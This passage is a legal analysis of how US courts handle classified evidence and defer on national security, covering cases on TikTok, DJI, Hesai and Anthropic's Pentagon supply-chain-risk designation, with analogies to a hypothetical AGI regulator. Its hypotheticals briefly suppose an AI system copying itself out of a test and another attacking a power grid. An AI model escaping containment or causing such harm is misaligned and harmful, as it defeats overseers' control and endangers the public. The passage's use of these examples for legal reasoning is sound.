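The government also used the privilege in 2025 to withhold facts from a judge asking whether officials had disobeyed him. On March 15, in *J.G.G. v. Trump*, Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington temporarily blocked the removal of Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. He said in court that any planes carrying them should turn back. Two planes already in the air continued, and the passengers were imprisoned in El Salvador.

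Boasberg asked when the planes had taken off, left American airspace and landed, when the passengers had left American custody, and how many of them the government had removed under the 1798 law. He was willing to receive the answers privately. In a March 19 order, he noted that the government had not claimed the details were classified and that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had already made many facts about the operation public. He was therefore unsure how answering could endanger state secrets.

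Five days later the government formally claimed the privilege and refused to give Boasberg anything more, even in private. In supporting declarations, Rubio and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, argued that disclosure could damage cooperation with foreign governments, much the same harm that the CIA had predicted in *Zubaydah*. The government's claim in *Zubaydah* was stronger in one respect, because no official had confirmed that the CIA site was in Poland. Here, officials had publicised the operation themselves, though not the exact times that Boasberg wanted.

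On April 7 the Supreme Court set aside Boasberg's orders blocking the removals, ruling that the Venezuelans should have sued in Texas, where the government was holding them. On April 16 Boasberg found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt by ignoring his orders while they were in force. The public record was enough for that finding, so he did not need to decide whether the flight details were privileged. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit threw out the finding in August. In November the full court declined to rehear the case but allowed him to continue his inquiry, and in December a panel paused it again. None of those rulings decided whether the flight times were state secrets.

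## Secret evidence against technology companies, 2021 to 2026

In lawsuits by technology companies, the government has usually offered its secret evidence to the judge alone, whereas in the deportation case it refused to show a judge at all. Judges have tried to decide the companies' cases without the secret evidence. They succeeded in cases about China Telecom and TikTok because the government's public evidence was strong enough. This approach failed in August 2026 in a case about the drone maker DJI, where the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation on one essential point and the trial judge had supplied his own instead of reading the Pentagon's.

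### Early rulings on public evidence

In early 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung sued over a Pentagon list of "Communist Chinese military companies" in which Americans could not invest. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended both listings. Part of the case against Xiaomi was an award that its founder had received, but Contreras did not think the award showed that the Chinese state effectively controlled the company. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including the maker of a well-known chilli sauce, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). Classified material played no visible part in either ruling, and the companies could read the Pentagon's reasons and explain why they were weak.

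In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary to provide telephone services in the United States, because it decided that the Chinese government could exploit those services. The U.S. government also had classified evidence, some of it from surveillance, and the company had fought its use. In December 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision without relying on the classified evidence, because it found the Commission's reasons sufficient on the unclassified record.

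### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025 unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The law named both companies, so no agency had to make a finding about them. TikTok argued in the D.C. Circuit that the law violated the First Amendment.

Government lawyers defended the law on the grounds that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw. The lawyers filed sworn statements from intelligence, FBI and Justice Department officials, with many passages blacked out in the public versions. Lawfare describes much of the government's evidence as classified. In its *Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), TikTok complained of "significant ex parte submissions" and said the government had repeatedly admitted having no evidence that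 China had ever done either thing.

TikTok had asked the court to refuse the secret material or else appoint a special master, an outsider who helps a court with a particular task. It argued that a special master could make it less unfair to use evidence the company had not seen. On December 6, 2024, the D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), relying on the public filings. A week later, the D.C. Circuit (2024) noted in an order that it had denied the request for a special master as moot, since there was nothing left for one to do. It did not decide whether TikTok could have had one if the judges had needed the secret evidence.

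The Supreme Court took the case on December 18, heard argument on January 10, 2025, and unanimously upheld the law a week later. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) states in a footnote that the Court relied on the public record and did not use the classified evidence.

The Supreme Court could uphold the TikTok law without relying on secret evidence partly because the government did not have to prove much. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data, since it had better ways to gather intelligence. The justices answered that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions. They found it reasonable to infer the danger from China's long effort to collect data on Americans and from Chinese laws that let the state demand companies' data. The government could therefore win without any secret evidence it may have had that China had already misused TikTok.

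Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately. He was pleased that the Court had not considered evidence "shielded from petitioners and their counsel", and he thought that secret evidence in court raised "obvious constitutional concerns". He quoted a 1959 case about an engineer who had lost his security clearance, in which the Court said that a person must usually see the government's evidence to show that it is untrue. Gorsuch accepted that some procedure might give a company a similar chance in a case involving classified evidence, and he suggested that Congress, or the committee that oversees the federal courts' rules, might study the question. No other justice joined his opinion, and he had only a week after the argument to write it, so it shows his concern but does not set a rule that a company could enforce.

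### A heading with nothing under it

A law enacted in January 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listed companies cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security and lose access to some grants and loans. From 2027, the Pentagon also cannot buy their products through third parties (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*).

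The Pentagon first put DJI, the world's largest drone maker, on the list in October 2022, without warning. In July 2023 DJI asked to be removed, and it filed two FOIA requests to learn the reasons for its listing. The Pentagon gave DJI its internal report only in September 2024, after the company announced that it would sue. DJI sued that October. In January 2025 the Pentagon listed the company again, based on a new report.

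Part of the new report concerned whether DJI was a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Both sides read this phrase as setting two requirements. DJI had to fall into one of several categories, such as companies that knowingly receive certain kinds of help from the Chinese government, and it had to contribute to China's defence industry. The section on the second requirement was headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", and the Pentagon blacked out every word beneath the heading. It filed the complete report for only the trial judge, Paul Friedman, to read.

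In March 2025, DJI asked Friedman to order the Pentagon to show DJI's lawyers the classified information, arguing that the court could not evaluate the listing without the information behind it (Export Compliance Daily, *DJI Says Pentagon Should Be Ordered to Produce Confidential Info*, 2025). In July, Friedman said he might need to see the secret reasoning himself (Foretek, *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case*, 2025), but by the time he ruled in September, he had decided he did not need to.

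Friedman reasoned that a company contributes to China's defence industry if it makes a product with substantial military uses. The unclassified record showed that soldiers in Russia and Ukraine had modified DJI drones to carry small explosives. DJI replied that it banned military use of its drones and did not sell to armies, but Friedman considered these policies irrelevant to what the drones could do. He upheld the finding on that basis, without knowing whether the Pentagon had reasoned the same way.

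Friedman was much stricter about the reasons he could read, and he rejected three of the Pentagon's findings. The Pentagon said that the Chinese state indirectly owned DJI, but it could show only that a state fund had a stake of unknown size. It said that DJI was affiliated with a Chinese ministry because one employee had once worked on a ministry project and DJI had helped draft a safety standard. It also linked DJI to an industrial zone in Xi'an, partly by implying that the company's headquarters was there, when it is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away.

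DJI acknowledged during the lawsuit that it rented an office in a Xi'an zone. Friedman would not let the Pentagon rely on that fact, because it was not in the administrative record and the Pentagon had not mentioned it when it made its decision. He cited the Supreme Court's warning against justifications that agencies offer only after they have decided. But he accepted the same kind of justification from the government's lawyers on the redacted section.

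Friedman upheld only one of the four findings that the Pentagon explained at least partly in public. That gives some reason to doubt the fifth, which DJI could not read and Friedman had not read, though not a strong one, because the Pentagon may have classified its best material and published the rest. But DJI found the mistake about its headquarters because it knew where they were, and a judge reading a secret report alone might not have noticed it.

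### The reversal under the Chenery rule

The D.C. Circuit reversed Friedman on this point on August 14, 2026. Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that Friedman's approach was a "straightforward violation" of the Chenery rule. Congress had given the decision about DJI to the secretary, so the court could uphold it only for the reasons the secretary gave.

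Government lawyers argued that other evidence in the unclassified record could support the finding. Garcia asked readers to imagine that the redacted passage had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers now stressed. The court did not know whether the secretary had considered those facts, or why he might have found them persuasive. Judges could not supply his reasoning for him, however obvious the military uses of a drone might be.

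The lawyers also asked the appeal judges to read the secret report themselves. The judges declined because they normally review a question only after a trial judge has decided it. Friedman may now read the classified explanation and decide whether it supports the finding. The panel also left him free to decide whether DJI or its lawyers should receive "some form of access" to the classified record.

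When an agency has given inadequate reasons, a court applying *Chenery* usually sends the case back to the agency. Here the secretary had apparently given reasons, and the trial judge only had to read them in the file. The rule therefore does not require an agency to publish its reasons. An AGI body that fully explained its decision in a classified memorandum could still win if a judge read the memorandum and found it adequate. But the body could not defend its decision with reasons its lawyers found in the public file while the memorandum went unread.

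Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, interviewed DJI's lead lawyer, Derek Shaffer, a week after the ruling. Shaffer said his team had relied on a partner's top-secret clearance in asking to see the evidence. He doubted that the classified record justified the listing, a view to be expected from DJI's lawyer. DJI was still on the list while the case went back to Friedman, who appears to have published no ruling on the secret report or on access by early December 2026.

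### What DJI lost

DJI lost its other three arguments on appeal. One was that the Pentagon had denied it due process by listing it without notice. Being called a Chinese military company harms a firm's reputation, but that harm alone does not trigger the right to due process. The company must also lose a legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts, or be largely shut out of its business as a result.

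DJI had clearly lost its eligibility for Pentagon contracts. But on appeal it argued only that the listing shut it out of its business, so the judges treated the argument based on lost eligibility as forfeited. DJI had lost two major customers, and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones. But it was still the market leader, with about 90% of the global consumer market according to testimony the judges cited. They held that losses of this kind fell well short of shutting a company out of its business.

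The second argument concerned help from the Chinese government. A planning agency with ties to the military had named DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". According to a news article in the record, such centres received tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan, about $2 million. DJI said in its brief that it had never benefited from the title. The judges replied that its lawyers' assertion could not outweigh the article, and that the secretary could reasonably infer that a company with a history of seeking subsidies was using these benefits too.

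DJI might have done better if it had seen the article before the Pentagon decided, because a sworn statement from its finance department would then have been in the record. DJI also responded too late on its ownership. During the lawsuit, an executive swore that the state fund had stopped investing in June 2023, but Friedman agreed with the government that the statement came too late for him to consider.

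Finally, DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said had the same title and made products with military uses. The judges answered that an agency must explain why it treats similar companies differently only if it has already taken a position on them. Without that limit, it would have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. By this reasoning, an AGI body could suspend one laboratory's system without examining its competitors' systems. If it had already approved a similar system, it would have to explain the difference, but the explanation might be in a classified file that the laboratory could not read.

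### The argument that worked for Hesai

Four days later, in Hesai's case, a different panel accepted the due process argument that DJI had not made. Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar sensors, which measure distance with light and help cars steer themselves. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2024. Hesai sued, and in October the Pentagon removed it from the list and immediately put it back, with additional reasons and evidence.

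In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) compared the listing to notices in a 1971 case. A police chief had posted the notices in liquor shops to forbid the sale of alcohol to a named woman. They damaged her reputation and took away a right that other people had. The Pentagon's list did the same to Hesai by making it ineligible for some government contracts and funding. Hesai did not need to name a contract it planned to seek. Friedman had faulted DJI for not saying that it meant to bid, so DJI would probably have won on this ground too if it had raised the argument on appeal.

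The court applied the requirements from its terrorist-list rulings, so the Pentagon owed Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before the listing became final. The government objected that a company given notice might hide its ties to the Chinese state by moving assets or concealing its owners. The judges accepted that a specific danger could justify delaying the notice. But Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, and the government had not explained what the company would hide if warned again.

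The court also refused to call the error harmless. The government argued that Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result, but the judges said they could not presume a reply would have made no difference, especially when the Pentagon had added new evidence that Hesai had no chance to answer. In *Al Haramain*, the Oregon charity case, the Ninth Circuit made the charity prove that better notice could have changed the outcome. The D.C. Circuit's approach is fairer to a company that does not yet know all the reasons against it.

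Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure, as the groups on the terrorist list had stayed on theirs. The right Hesai won also covers only unclassified evidence. If the Pentagon had followed the same procedure with DJI, the company could have answered the claims about its ownership and headquarters in time, but it would still have received only a heading, with nothing under it, on its contribution to China's defence industry.

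### Public reasons and secret reasons

Judges now have a workable way to handle a partly secret explanation. If the agency's public reasons are enough to support its decision, they can decide on those reasons alone. If an essential reason is secret, they have to read it. In *DJI*, the Pentagon had given a public ground and a classified ground for saying that DJI received Chinese government help, and the panel upheld that finding on the public one. The Pentagon had given no public ground for saying that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, so the panel sent that finding back for a judge to read the classified reason.

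Deciding a case on the public reasons alone is fairer to the company, which can answer everything the court relies on. But the classified file may contain evidence against those reasons, a risk that the *DJI* opinion does not discuss. Suppose an AGI body announces that it suspended a company's system because the system copied itself out of a test, and a classified annex records that an engineer had told it to. A judge who read only the public record could uphold the suspension even though the body's own evidence undermined it. *State Farm* forbids an agency from giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, but nobody outside the body could invoke that rule without knowing about the annex. A careful judge might order the body to say whether its classified file contained anything that weakened its public reasons, and then read those passages.

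*Chenery* did not prevent the Supreme Court from upholding the TikTok law on the public record, because the rule applies only to agencies. Congress does not have to state its reasons when it passes a law. In a First Amendment case, the justices may ask whether the government's stated purpose was the real one, and they did look at a House committee's report on TikTok. But they also relied on explanations that officials had written for the lawsuit, which *Overton Park* would normally exclude in a case about an agency's decision.

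The justices could also uphold the TikTok law on only one of the government's two purposes. They concluded that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone, and did not decide whether the fear of manipulated content could justify it. A judge reviewing the DJI listing could not uphold it by asking what a sensible secretary would have decided about drones. If Congress banned a particular AI system by name, government lawyers could defend the ban much as they defended the TikTok law, but if an AGI body imposed the ban, they would be limited to the body's own reasons. The TikTok law leaves decisions about other foreign-controlled apps to the president, so a challenge to one of those decisions could again raise the question of which reasons the government may rely on.

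### Two rules for secret filings

How much Friedman can share with DJI's lawyers depends partly on Section 1260H(f), which Congress added to the Chinese military companies law in December 2024. In court challenges to listings that rest on classified evidence, it allows the government to give that evidence to the judge "ex parte and in camera". Congress wrote a much more detailed rule in 2018, 41 U.S.C. 1327, for orders that exclude a supplier from federal purchasing as a supply-chain risk. That rule governs challenges like the one the AI company Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

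| | Section 1260H(f) | 41 U.S.C. 1327 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company sues | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |
| What the government may file in secret | Classified information on which it based the listing | Classified information and several other protected kinds, such as privileged law enforcement material |
| Who may see the secret part | The judge; the provision does not mention anyone else | The judges only |
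| What the company receives | Not stated | The unclassified record, except for privileged or otherwise protected material |
| Standard of review | Not stated, so the APA's usual tests apply | Tests close to the APA's, but secret evidence can supply the "substantial support" a decision needs |

The most important difference for a company is who may read the secret evidence. Section 1260H(f) lets the government give classified information to the judge alone, but it does not forbid the judge to show some of it to a lawyer with a security clearance. The main sanctions statute has a provision with almost the same wording, and the Ninth Circuit in *Al Haramain* still told the Treasury to consider a cleared lawyer or an unclassified summary. The D.C. Circuit apparently saw no obstacle in section 1260H(f) either, since it quoted the provision and still left Friedman to decide what access DJI would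 get.

Section 1327 does not let a supplier's cleared lawyer read the secret evidence. That part of the record goes only to the court, and the judges may not release it to the company. To get access for its lawyer, a supplier would have to argue that the Constitution requires it despite the statute. No court in the cases described so far has held that it does.

The standards of review under sections 1327 and 1260H differ less than they appear to. Section 1327 closely follows the terrorist-list statute's wording on secret evidence. Section 1260H has no such wording, but in *Jifry*, the case of the two pilots, the D.C. Circuit upheld an agency's decision after reading classified evidence that no statute had expressly allowed. The Chenery rule should apply under both provisions, so even in a section 1327 case, judges would need to find the official's own reasons somewhere in the record, though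 only the judges could check whether the government's lawyers were keeping to those reasons.

In 2024 Congress also required the Pentagon to publish its justification for each company on the unclassified list. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed DJI again and gave public reasons, including a Chinese government award called "Single Champion" and a claimed affiliation with the People's Armed Police. It said DJI contributed to China's defence industry because of the help DJI received, its ties to a ministry and its presence in an industrial zone. The Pentagon did not separately explain what DJI contributed.

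That omission may be deliberate. The August ruling assumed that the law requires a separate finding of contribution, but only because both sides agreed that it does. If a court later decides that any company in one of the listed categories counts as a contributor, the Pentagon will no longer need the section it blacked out. Friedman rejected that reading in Hesai's case in 2025, and the D.C. Circuit has not ruled on it.

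An AGI body's statute could combine the better parts of these laws by requiring public reasons and letting a judge share secret evidence with a cleared lawyer or engineer. If Congress copied section 1327 instead, judges could not share that evidence with anyone on the company's side.

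## How far judges defer on national security, 1988 to 2026

A judge who has read a secret file still has to decide how far to trust it. Judge Friedman, for instance, may now read the classified paragraphs on DJI and find little more than an analyst's opinion that the company's drones strengthen China's army. He would know the Pentagon's reason but might have no way to check it. Deference is the weight a judge gives to the government's judgment. Judges defer heavily on national security, but much more on some questions than on others.

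### Law, facts and predictions

Suppose Congress lets an AGI body shut down any AI system that poses "a serious danger to the public", and the body shuts one down after a classified test. The company might argue that these words do not cover a harm that would happen only if a foreign government stole the system, which is a question of law. It might deny that the system copied itself out of the test, which is a question of fact. Or it might admit this but deny that the system would do the same in ordinary use, which is a question of prediction, and the file may contain no evidence that can settle it.

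Judges defer least on questions of law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), a case about whether herring-fishing companies had to pay for federally required observers on their boats, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges may still find such a reading persuasive. Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on section 706 of the APA and left in place that section's deferential tests for factual findings and policy choices.

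Congress can still leave a decision to an agency's discretion. If the statute covered any system that the AGI body "considers" a serious danger, a judge would have to respect that wording and would mostly check that the body had considered the matter reasonably. The wording could therefore give the body much of the freedom that agencies lost in *Loper Bright*.

A judge reviewing an agency's factual finding asks only whether the evidence could reasonably support it, and usually requires even less for a prediction. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, saying that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". An AGI body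 could cite that phrase in nearly every case. But the Commission had held public proceedings and openly discussed the uncertainties, so its critics could answer its reasoning and the justices could see what it had considered.

### A labourer's clearance

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him the security clearance his job required. It cited convictions for assault and a gun offence, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and a past drinking problem. He lost his job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

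In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying Egan a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that an official who decides on a clearance is predicting how someone will behave, perhaps under pressure from people the official cannot identify. He thought an outside body without expertise could not judge how much of that risk was acceptable. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress had given employees like Egan a hearing on those reasons.

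Government lawyers cite *Egan* in all kinds of security cases, but it is narrower than they often suggest. It concerned a security clearance, which nobody has a right to, whereas a company may well have a right to keep its licence. Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to interfere in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could tell judges to examine an AGI body's reasons. The ruling would matter more if a company wanted its lawyer or engineer to read secret evidence, because a court would probably not ask whether officials had a good reason for refusing that person a clearance.

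### Lessons in peaceful protest

Federal law forbids Americans to give "material support," including training and expert advice, to groups on the State Department's terrorist list. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group fighting in Turkey, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid even this.

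Chief Justice Roberts rejected the government's argument that the statute regulated conduct, holding that in this case it regulated speech and needed closer scrutiny. But he deferred to the government's prediction that lessons in peaceful methods would help terrorists. The lessons might let a group spend the money it saved on weapons, gain respectability, or use negotiations to buy time. Roberts relied on findings by Congress and a State Department official's sworn statement, and wrote that officials in this field must often use "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

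Justice Stephen Breyer found no evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations had these effects, and thought the same reasoning could justify banning almost any speech with a listed group. He was right that the majority had accepted a plausible chain of events without asking how likely it was. The Project could attack the evidence because it was public, but still lost. Access to an AGI body's classified file might therefore help a company much less than it hoped in a dispute over what a system might do in future. But Congress and the executive had both made the prediction about terrorist groups, and Roberts gave weight to their agreement. An agency acting alone would have a weaker claim to that degree of deference.

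### Invented reasons

Deference assumes that officials really made the judgment they describe. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal papers showed that he had wanted the question soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

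Roberts thought the evidence could have supported Ross's choice, but he joined the Court's four liberal justices to send the decision back because the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". Lawyers call such a false reason a pretext. Judges normally look behind an agency's stated reasons only after a strong showing of bad faith. The challengers made that showing partly because the trial judge had ordered the department to produce more documents. A company challenging an AGI body's decision would find it hard to do the same if the emails revealing the real reason were classified.

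The Court had been less suspicious in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), about a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. President Donald Trump had earlier called for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The justices upheld the order by five votes to four because a reasonable person could connect it to security and it followed a review by several agencies. The government had not published the agencies' report, which was only 17 pages long. Roberts answered that the page count revealed little about the report's substance. That is true, but nobody outside the government could judge the substance without seeing the report.

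The cases are hard to reconcile fully. One difference is that *Hawaii* concerned the president's power over who enters the country, which judges review especially lightly, while the census case was an ordinary APA challenge to a cabinet secretary's decision.

### One memorandum, two designations

In 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's case against the AI company Anthropic and reached opposite results within a month. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses", Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

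On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a ban on defence contractors doing business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The main justification for both designations was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

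The statutes define the risk differently. The risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 is that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise "subvert" it. The risk under 41 U.S.C. 4713 is that "any person" may do such things to a wider range of information technology, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California, but had to challenge the section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit.

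Secrecy does not explain why the courts disagreed, although Congress had allowed for it under both statutes. The D.C. Circuit could have received classified evidence privately, and section 3252 restricts court review when the government limits disclosure. Lawfare suggested that this restriction might protect only the decision to withhold information, not the designation itself. Neither ruling appears to have depended on these provisions or on classified evidence. Anthropic had the Michael memorandum, which the California judge described as the government's entire rationale, and the D.C. majority took the Pentagon's reasons largely from the same document.

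### The California ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March. Both sides then agreed that she could decide the case on the written record, according to Lawfare, and she ruled on August 27. She called that record "slim". The memorandum postdated two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging.

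The memorandum's main argument had also failed. Michael had relied on Anthropic being able to access its models after the Pentagon had installed them, but by the time Lin ruled, nobody disputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

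Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had not acted as if they did. Days before acting, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential. Immediately after he acted, the Pentagon was still negotiating, and an official wrote "we are very close here". The government was also discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The Pentagon had earlier given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its record contained no finding of a supply-chain risk before March 2.

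Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it the warning and hearing that due process required. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that the designation was arbitrary. The government admitted procedural errors under the statute, and she found that they had caused harm. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on security and that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but, as in the census case, the government's stated reason did not seem to be the real one.

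Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. case, agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

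### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

That uncertainty decided the other case, in which the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

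The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disputed whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive's questions about the operation made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

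Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" its product under section 4713 without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no back door into installed models, but this did not reassure him, because the company shaped each new version through training and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one for ever. He also let Hegseth break completely with Anthropic without investigating every contractor's use of Claude. The majority considered it the Secretary's task to balance the risks of a new technology.

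The majority found no violation of due process, because urgency justified acting first and hearing from Anthropic later. It considered any mistake about notice under the statute harmless, since Anthropic had received the supporting documents on March 19 and replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, another panel of the same court had refused to presume that a reply would have made no difference. Anthropic's position was worse than Hesai's because its reply had already failed. But Anthropic had to persuade an official who had publicly denounced it months before, so that failure is weak evidence that an earlier reply would also have failed.

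On free speech, Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. Talks continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults, such as "sanctimonious rhetoric", were a poor guide to whether the government had acted lawfully.

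### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim. Section 4713 lists manipulation after sabotage and maliciously adding an unwanted function. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of those terms, as requiring intentionally subversive and deceptive conduct. Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions and enforced them. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

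If Henderson's dissent is right about the legal meaning of "manipulate", the designation would be unlawful even if the Pentagon's doubts about Claude were completely sincere. She was not generally reluctant to trust the executive, having accepted in 2010 that classified evidence could support a terrorist listing. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat. The majority does at least seem to have interpreted the statute for itself, as *Loper Bright* requires.

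Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

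### Why the courts disagreed

The different statutes explain part of the result. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Much of her evidence also matters less under section 4713. Hegseth would hardly have threatened to compel supplies from a company he thought would sabotage its software, but he might well have done so if he thought the software was excellent and the company might refuse to let him use it.

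The judges also considered different versions of the product. Lin considered the model already running on the Pentagon's systems, which Anthropic could not monitor or switch off, while Katsas considered the next version, which the company would train according to its own principles. Both were right about the technology. The Pentagon could avoid unwanted changes by keeping an old model, but it would then fall behind technologically.

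The statutes do not explain why the two courts disagreed about retaliation, because both applied the same First Amendment. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, rather than its general campaigning, set off the dispute. It is weaker evidence of why officials went beyond ending the contract. Lin reviewed more severe measures, including the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. That ban is easier to explain as punishment than as protection for military software.

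Both judges could study these questions because Anthropic had read the accusations. If Michael's memorandum had been classified and shown only to the judge, the judge might have accepted the claim about access to installed models. The claim sounded plausible and came from the Pentagon's senior research official, and a judge without technical staff would have had little reason to doubt it. This is an inference, but an AGI body's file could easily contain the same kind of mistake.

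### Are judges competent to decide?

In *Humanitarian Law Project*, Roberts repeated an earlier remark that judges' "lack of competence" in collecting evidence and drawing inferences about national security is "marked". The best-known academic defence of that view is Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that in an emergency the executive has better information and can act faster, while judges have few precedents that fit. They concede that officials make mistakes, but they say judges cannot reliably tell which decisions are mistaken, so closer review would cause delay without making the government's decisions more accurate.

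The argument in *Terror in the Balance* is strongest in the first hours of a crisis. If an AGI body ordered a company to disconnect a system that was attacking a power grid, a judge should be slow to intervene. The argument is much weaker six months later, when the system is off, the body has had time to write down its reasons and the company is going out of business. The book is about emergencies, which most licensing decisions would not be.

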